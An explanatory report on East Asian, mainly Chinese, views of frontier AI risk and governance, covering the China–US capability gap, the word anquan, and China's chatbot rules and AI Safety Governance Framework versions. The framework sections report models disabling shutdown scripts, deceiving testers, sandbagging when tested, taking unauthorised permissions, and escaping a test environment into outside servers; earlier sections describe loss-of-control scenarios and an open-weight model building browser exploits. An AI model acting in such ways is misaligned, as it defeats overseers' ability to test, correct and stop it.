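# How East Asian countries see advanced AI and its governance

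## What is advanced AI, and who speaks for East Asia on it?

"East Asia" here means China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all near the centre of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Chinese companies train models that come close to the best American ones, and firms in the other three supply much of the hardware that all such models run on. All four governments have AI policies, but their scientists, companies and citizens do not always share the official view.

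### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse images, whereas older systems did a single job, such as ranking search results. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a frontier model in December 2026 and will stop being one when other models surpass it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, so that one system could do the work of an accountant, a programmer and a research chemist. Some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A recent trial gives some sense of how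 far current models are from AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with one attempt at each and no human help. No model reliably met the group's standards (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short on open-ended work such as designing experiments.

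Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every task. For instance, a single superintelligent system could outdo every specialist in a research institute at once. In September 2026, however, President Trump ordered all federal departments and agencies to write "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A US government text about superintelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot. Chinese and Japanese scientists nearly always use the word in the older sense, which is also how it is used below.

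An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. With a closed model, such as Claude, users send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the model itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both kinds. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) describes the benefits and drawbacks of openness. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it remaining available. But the developer cannot monitor them, ban them or take the model back once it is released, and anyone with some skill can remove its safeguards.

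### What could go badly wrong

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Researchers usually sort it by how the harm would come about.

Misuse means somebody causes the harm on purpose. The gravest example is using AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Cyberattacks are the other standard example, and the evidence for them is more direct. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

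An accident can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent that helps run a power grid might misjudge a fault and black out a region.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A model might copy itself to outside servers and keep pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Loss of control could also happen more slowly, if officials and companies rely on AI for so many decisions that nobody can overrule it anymore. Loss of control on a catastrophic scale has no precedent, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Testing may not settle the question. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

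### What each country brings

Advanced AI chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. An American company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor, as it does most of the world's most advanced processors. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, are the main producers of the stacks of very fast memory that sit beside it. Japanese firms supply factories in Taiwan and South Korea with silicon wafers, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits on them, and many of the machines that coat, etch and clean them. A long stoppage in any of the three places would slow AI development everywhere, including in China.

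Chinese companies build the best open-weight models in the world, with far less computing power than their American rivals. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Companies can rent computers abroad, so these shares only roughly indicate who uses the computing power. American export controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022, account for part of the imbalance.

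Countries in the same supply chain have different security ties. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States and host American troops, so they have more to lose than most countries from an AI policy that offends the American government. Taiwan buys American weapons but has no defence treaty with the United States, and China claims the island as its own territory. China is the main rival of the United States in AI and in many other areas.

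### How far behind the frontier is China?

The most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score that high, had done so 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 by December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

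The lag measures how old a level of ability is, and it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. Comparing scores at a single moment can make the lag look even smaller. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that at its launch in October, Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

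The gap is wider on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, used an index built only from tests of hacking and related skills. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models at 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

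Government testers reached similar results using different methods. In July 2026 AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and a model nearly seven months older on the networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without today's safeguards.

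The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of test questions and found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public sets and eight to ten months behind on private sets. A likely reason is that public questions leak into training data and inflate scores, though closed models are exposed to the same leak. Open-weight models also struggled with practical work in Epoch's trial of its own staff's tasks, even when the task was well defined.

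All of these numbers compare open-weight models with closed ones. They work as a comparison of China with the United States only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. They also leave out unreleased models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Three to seven months is a fair estimate of the gap between models the public can use, but the gap between the laboratories is probably longer.

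### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-language writing on AI distinguishes the two. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and a secure system as one that is resilient to technical interference such as cyberattacks or theft of the model's code. In official Chinese, *anquan* also covers national security and the political security of the Communist Party.

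Translators have to choose. China's non-binding catalogue of AI risks has the Chinese title *Rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia*. Its official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, though "AI Security Governance Framework" would be just as faithful. An English reader would expect accidents and runaway systems from the one, and hackers and state secrets from the other. (Japanese and Korean cause less trouble, since both have separate everyday words for the two ideas.)

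Specialists have already disagreed over this ambiguity. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on the need to guard against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected in 2025 that the signatories work under a very different notion of *anquan* at home. Ten of the 17 had contributed to a standard from China's internet regulator that lists 31 "main *anquan* risks" for chatbots, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions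 and update it every month. One set of sample questions treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Colville is right that readers should not take the pledge's English wording at face value. The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that the companies were thinking mainly of political control. A standard for public chatbots would naturally focus on what they say, and a company can censor its model while also worrying about bioweapons. It is safest to judge a Chinese document by the risks it lists rather than by its title.

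### Whose view is a "national view"?

Singer and Colville were also arguing over whether a promise by companies reveals what "China" thinks. A sentence like "Japan favours light regulation" can describe government policy, expert judgement or public opinion, and the evidence for each is different.

Official policy appears in laws, plans, budgets, technical standards and leaders' speeches. These sources are public and can be dated, but governments write them with an audience in mind. A declaration for foreign diplomats may promise things that no ministry enforces at home, and an ambitious plan may get no funding. Readers can check official statements against what regulators punish, what the treasury pays for and which models the authorities hold back. In China, a speech by the top leader, a ministry's standard and an article in a state newspaper carry very different weight, but foreign readers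 often quote them as if they were equally authoritative.

The sources for expert opinion are research papers, open letters, interviews and the safety policies that companies publish. The main problem is selection bias, because foreigners mostly hear from scientists who write in English and travel to conferences on AI risk, and these scientists are the most likely to share foreign worries. Chinese experts also work within limits that the Party sets, and some contribute to standards as well as research. According to the China Media Project, two scientists who wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer also had input into the chatbot standard. An expert's signature does not commit a government either. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, are among the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not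 necessarily represent the views of any adviser or government. Companies' statements need separate treatment because companies have products to sell and licences to keep.

Public opinion surveys are hard to compare across countries and languages. A question about "AI" may make people think of a helpful chatbot in one country and job losses in another. Online panels over-represent young, urban and educated people, especially where part of the population is offline. Respondents in Japan tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do, which can make moderate views look like indecision. In China, some people will hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust a technology the state promotes. A gap of a few percentage points between two countries is therefore weak evidence that opinion differs. A forty-point gap probably reflects a real difference, though part of it may still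 come from how people answer.

Hardly any of these sources exist for North Korea. Its government has published very little about the dangers of advanced AI, and there is no open expert debate or independent polling to fill the gap. Mongolia is an open society, but its government has treated AI mainly as a tool for development, and few outsiders have studied its position on the most serious risks.

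## What does China's leadership hope for and fear from advanced AI?

China's leaders hope that AI will keep the economy growing as the population shrinks, and that other countries will come to rely on Chinese technology. They worry about falling behind the United States, about AI-assisted attacks on the Party's authority and, more openly since 2025, about humans losing control of AI systems. They mention all of these worries in their speeches, but speeches alone do not show which matter most to them.

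### From a Party decision to a "gray rhino"

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, as part of a long decision on reform. The committee tied the subject to national security, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The committee left the detailed measures for later.

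At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven men on the Party's top committee, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", Chinese official language for a highly probable threat that people neglect. He said China would not join in reckless competition, and he compared safety to a car's brakes, since a driver who cannot rely on them dare not accelerate. Concordia AI notes that top officials seldom call anything a gray rhino, and that government action tended to follow when they used the term in finance. But Ding applied it to competition between countries rather than to the technology itself, so his warning was also a complaint about American policy.

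The next month the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, discussed AI risks as a matter of public security, alongside natural disasters, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. In the same week the government replaced its 2005 plan for national emergencies. The new plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. It gave the bureaucracy a reason to watch for AI accidents but no new powers over the companies that train models.

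### AI Plus

The leadership's hopes are clearest in "AI Plus", the policy of spreading AI through the whole economy. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews with specialists, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains that the name means AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on through the other industries. The phrase entered the government's annual work report in 2024 and now appears throughout the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor, and has a full chapter on computing power. It sums up the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. That target rewards wide adoption, since a factory that runs a cheap, slightly dated model counts towards it as much as one that runs the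 best model in the world.

Economic trouble explains much of the leadership's enthusiasm for AI. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, domestic demand is weak, and a large share of its people are over 60. Robots and software could make up for some of the lost labor. But youth unemployment is about 19%, and automation could easily make that worse.

Party theorists are fairly frank about China's strengths and weaknesses in AI. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, a June 2026 essay in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), Yang Jianlei lists China's strengths as abundant electricity, a complete range of industries, huge amounts of data and millions of factories in which to try things out. He also admits that China still depends on foreigners for high-end training chips, that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks, and that Chinese researchers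 have been better at improving other people's ideas than at having new ones. In line with Marxist theory, he treats AI as a tool of production with no mind or moral responsibility of its own. He thinks talk of machines replacing humanity is confused and could lead to strategic misjudgement.

Official statistics support the claim that the industry is large. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, with over 6,200 companies. It also reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

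### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang made three suggestions, which Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised as wide access, joint innovation and joint governance. A year later, Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time and made safety a separate point. The official English text of his speech, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, sets out four "observations".

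Xi first called on countries to share technology, encourage open source and use AI in old and new industries. He then said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity", and that governments should build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control". He also asked developers and governments to respect the diversity of cultures, and called for global rules, with an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries. He welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

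Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" as part of his point about control. He named no country, but the obvious target is the United States, which limits sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. Pairing the objection with a call for control lets Beijing support safety measures while rejecting any that would keep technology from China. Yet China's leaders also use the concept broadly. They treat AI as part of national security at home, and in July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) cite those reports as a sign that Beijing may adopt the kind of restriction it condemns.

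Near the end, Xi asked for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is his first known mention of loss of control in relation to AI specifically. In January 2026 he had raised it for future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati takes as a hint that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how people use them. She is not sure that China's leaders share the concern of many Western researchers that a capable AI might pursue goals of its own. Chinese AI policy has long used the word "controllable", and officials have applied it to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

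*Let the Fine Steed of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily*, on the website of *Qiushi* (求是网, 2026), quotes Xi's Chinese formula as *anquan, kekao, kekong*, or "safe, reliable and controllable". The official English translation is "safe, secure and controllable", which uses two words for *anquan* and omits "reliable".

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest statement about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it contains no call to slow down. Still, the journal's editors chose to print it deliberately, and it contrasts sharply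 with Yang's dismissal of such fears five months earlier.

China's security services, by contrast, focus mostly on the danger of AI in others' hands. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in *Qiushi* about AI's role in choosing targets and fighting battles in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). In September Chen warned publicly that AI could power "cognitive warfare" against China and endanger its "political security, institutional security and ideological security".

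### What comes first when development and security conflict?

Officials say that China must "balance development and security". The *Qiushi* website explains the slogan by warning that stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is recklessness. Ding's comparison of safety to brakes makes the same point. Officials don't have to choose between the two goals when safety measures also help growth, for instance by making companies confident enough to buy AI. The slogan gives no guidance on measures that would make AI safer but slow its progress.

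A December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, shows why it is hard to argue for slowing AI development in China. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay covers risks such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI-aided weapons, but also the risk that China develops AI more slowly than other countries. If falling behind is itself a security threat, a pause meant to reduce the other risks could increase this one.

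The leadership's actions give a better idea of its priorities than its statements do, and controlling political content comes first. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the internet regulator and pass the regulator's tests of the model's output. Developers told Graylin they find the existing rules burdensome, but the government has kept them.

The leadership's next priority is economic growth. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, says that when the government issued its 2023 rules on generative AI, it also told regulators to keep prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring well-meant innovation. In March 2025 the standing committee of China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, which left a general AI law a long way off. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina in July 2026 that China still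 imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, as opposed to the products built on them.

China's leaders have so far put growth ahead of precautions against catastrophe. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) on the *Qiushi* website, illustrates this attitude. It appeared a week after Xi's speech, and after the American company OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong takes the incident seriously and writes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but insists that refusing to develop or use AI is not the answer. Zhong faults the European Union for strict rules that hold back innovation and the United States for leaving safety to the market. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety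 Debate?* that in September the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier AI development as "fearmongering".

This ranking could change. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. The real test would come if regulators judged, for nonpolitical reasons, that a commercially valuable model was too dangerous to release.

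### Is Beijing racing towards AGI?

Many China specialists think Beijing has goals other than reaching AGI first. They are answering a common argument among Americans who oppose slowing AI development, that China would carry on regardless and get there first. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing seeks dominance through cheap, open models that other countries will adopt. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) likewise argues that Beijing cares mainly about spreading the use of AI and gaining global influence.

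AI Plus is the best evidence for this view because it is what the leadership actually plans and measures. Sheehan says Xi sees AI as a way to improve a great many industries, while Americans judge every new result by how close it brings AGI. Local officials' incentives also fit this view. Graylin reports that their superiors assess them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor would do better on those measures with ten automated factories than with one very expensive training run. Loke adds that a government would be unlikely to encourage its companies to give their models away if it believed a lead of a few months would decide everything.

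The evidence for a race to AGI comes mainly from Chinese companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, believes they are more serious about AGI than most observers think, and calls himself an outlier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal. A leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The companies also go to the trouble of renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad to train frontier models, because they cannot buy the chips in China.

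DeepSeek's ambitions are hard to separate from the Chinese government's, because the state now owns part of the company and its investors expect the state to underwrite its success. Beijing could be pursuing AGI by backing people who want to build it, without ever announcing the goal.

The chip shortage makes it harder to tell whether China's leaders care about AGI, because a government with too few chips would promote cheap models and practical uses either way. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' behaviour to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. Yang's essay presents the shortage as an advantage, predicting that foreign restrictions will free China from the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity and steer it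 to a path that suits it better. Yang may be sincere, but the shortage also gives people in China a reason to want to believe this.

The two sides also mean different things by AGI. Chinese laboratories, in Graylin's account, define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose work Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Many Americans expect a sudden leap as software improves software. By the Chinese definition, AI Plus and AGI are nearly the same project, because the factories that adopt AI also supply the experience it needs. Racing to build superintelligence as a decisive weapon would be a different project, and there is little public evidence that China's leaders are doing so. They most likely put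 adoption first and are glad to have companies that pursue more ambitious goals.

Better evidence may come from how the government allocates chips as they become less scarce. Paul Triolo, another of Graylin's co-authors, expects China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, to expand its advanced production and the government to help decide who gets the chips. If most went to one or two laboratories for very large training runs, the case that China is racing to build advanced AI would be much stronger. Triolo expects the first users of Huawei's newest large system to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and other state firms. That fits a focus on adoption, although the leading private laboratories would rather have Nvidia chips anyway.

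Another sign would be secrecy, since a government that thought it was close to a decisive lead would probably stop its companies from publishing their best models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said in July 2026 that they felt no pressure to stop. China has since moved to control exports of some AI technology, but in October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that this was "not the end of open weight". Even a ban on publishing models would not clearly show that Beijing thought it was close to such a lead, because it might also want to prevent misuse or stop know-how leaking abroad. The absence of a secret state project from the published five-year plans proves little, because such a project would not appear in them.

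### Safety for whom?

In official usage, *anquan* puts the Party's political security first, so Alex Colville's objection to the companies' safety pledge, made for the China Media Project, also applies to the leadership's words. This priority affects the answers Chinese models give. In 2025 Colville asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The answers from DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models included no programmes and praised the government's work. The answer from Alibaba's model included some programmes but added similar praise. The model from Zhipu, which regularly sends staff to international meetings on AI safety, also answered a question about Taiwan's democratisation by denying that there had been any.

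A handful of questions to three models is only an illustration. The regulator's standard is firmer evidence, because companies have to follow it. Colville also writes that some safety researchers see AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, what the regulator counts as making a model safe would be part of the danger.

Conversations in Shanghai a year later partly support Colville's account. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that CBRN misuse gets little attention. Graylin also found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

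As with the companies, though, the leadership can practise censorship and still fear disaster. The Politburo discussed AI risks alongside floods and unsafe food, and the 2024 think-tank essay recommended preventing the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator highlighted loss of control and risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, had the impression that the meaning of *anquan* is widening. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The party's desire for control also gives it reasons of its own to dislike AI that nobody controls.

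Lu suggests that the tone changed because Chinese models are now approaching the frontier, so catastrophe no longer looks like a distant problem for other countries. Lu leaves open whether the new tone is sincere or a way to win over foreign governments and customers.

Colville is right that forbidden speech is the concern that has had the force of law. Test questions about it don't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and writing them takes up staff time that could go to testing for that. In July, Graylin advised foreign negotiators to talk about terrorists and criminals who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, because proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed. That advice may already be out of date, since it came before the regulator's statement in September and the *Qiushi* article in November.

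## How do China's rules and standards deal with the gravest risks?

China's binding AI rules mainly govern what chatbots tell the public. AI-aided weapons and loss of control over AI are covered mostly by voluntary guidelines. But those guidelines have become much more specific since 2024, and Chinese regulators often turn guidelines into requirements.

### How a Chinese AI rule comes about

Only the national legislature and its standing committee can pass laws. China has no general AI law, so regulators rely on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues more detailed regulations under these laws, usually together with other ministries. It publishes a draft, takes comments for about a month and issues a final text. It often calls this text "interim" so that it can make revisions quickly. Companies must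 obey these regulations, and CAC can suspend the services of those that don't.

Technical standards rank below the regulations. TC260, a committee that works under CAC's guidance, writes the main ones on AI safety. Most are formally voluntary, but when a regulation requires only that a chatbot's answers be lawful and safe, officials use the standard to decide whether they are. Companies help write the standards that will apply to them. Alibaba's cloud business, Huawei, Xiaomi and two state-owned banks were among the drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft guide on using AI safely.

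China can turn general guidance into standards quickly. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and within four months had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within a year of the framework's publication. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group just for AI safety. At its first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China*. But TC260's six priorities for 2026 are more everyday ones, such as AI agents, chatbots that imitate people, and personal data, and none is specifically about CBRN misuse or loss of control.

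The legislature has moved more slowly. In October 2025 its standing committee added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause, which took effect in January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision. *AI Safety in China* points out that the clause gives companies no new duties. The same issue of the newsletter found that new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies barely mentioned frontier risks.

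China's legislature has not drafted a general AI law, but legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law have been drafting their own versions. Both groups gave extreme risks more prominence in the spring of 2026. The academy's proposal would require developers to monitor and assess their models and take technical measures to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The university's scholars want safety standards for frontier models, emergency procedures and rules on who is responsible for an extreme risk. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas, which would make it easier for legislators to adopt a text. Neither group speaks for the government, and nobody outside the government knows whether a general AI law is coming.

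### What a chatbot has to pass before launch

CAC's main tool is a 2023 regulation on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Before a company can offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must file the service with CAC. The company tests its model against TC260's chatbot standard and sends the results to CAC's provincial office. Officials there put their own questions to the model and pass the file to Beijing. The company can launch the service once CAC accepts the filing.

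The standard covers 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. These pass marks make sense for offensive or illegal speech, where a censor can tolerate an occasional failure, but they would be far too low for biological weapons, where a single complete and correct answer could do enormous damage.

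The filing tests also largely leave out dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network or misleading testers. China turned its chatbot requirements into national standards in 2025, and these still focused on current harms, according to *AI Safety in China*. The 2023 regulation also exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and let its own staff use it for months before having to file. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks.

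Officials admit to some of these gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at CAC's technical support centre, told state media in September 2026 that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. In the same report, on China National Radio's website (央广网, 2026), an official researcher described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Such a system would be a big improvement if the checks covered dangerous abilities.

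### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024, and each version is longer and more concrete than the last. CAC guided the work, and the contributors to version 2.0 included leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. No version is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that a regulator can use the framework as a ruler to measure companies against (reprinted in 杭州网, 2026). A company that ignores it today might have trouble with a regulator later.

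Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, because the first version produced Chinese standards and CAC launched the second at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. However, TC260 publishes an official English translation, and it linked version 1.0 to China's diplomacy on AI governance. It released version 3.0 at the same annual cybersecurity event on September 14, 2026 (新华网, 2026). This was shortly before Xi met Trump, so TC260 probably had foreign readers in mind as well.

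The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already listed the danger that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles. Version 2.0 explains that training data inevitably includes knowledge with both peaceful and military uses, and that extremists could get at it through models that look up documents while they answer. One of its countermeasures is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets. This would help, but much of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons, and a model that can search the web may find what its developers left out.

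In its opening principles, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for work on shared norms for handling "catastrophic risks" from AI and for prompt measures against risks to human survival. The principles also describe promoting AI innovation as the "first priority".

The framework's treatment of **loss of control** changed the most. In 2024 it described the risk as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to *China Daily*. The proposed countermeasures were to keep final decisions with humans at critical stages and to build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

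Version 3.0 treats part of the danger as already present. TC260 now lists among the flaws of existing models that they may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A box describes reported cases in which some models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script, and others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In another reported case, a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score, which sounds very much like the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

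These cases are a problem for the previous year's remedy, an off switch, which is of limited use against a model that can disable it. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests less valid. In response, it repeats Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. The new version also has a long appendix on managing the risks of agents. In the preface, TC260 expresses more concern about self-improvement than earlier official texts did. It warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress outrun human foresight and control.

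**Open-weight models.** Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The only remedy it proposed was to "strengthen" assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer rightly find unsatisfying.

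Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot update every copy. TC260 criticises closed models too, since outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust their safety rules. It also sets out prohibited behaviour in downloading and using open models, according to the presenter in a fuller text of the television interview (华侨网, 2026). These prohibitions apply to people who download or use a model. A criminal abroad would ignore them, so they cannot replace a decision by the developer or the government on whether to publish the weights.

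### Has official concern grown?

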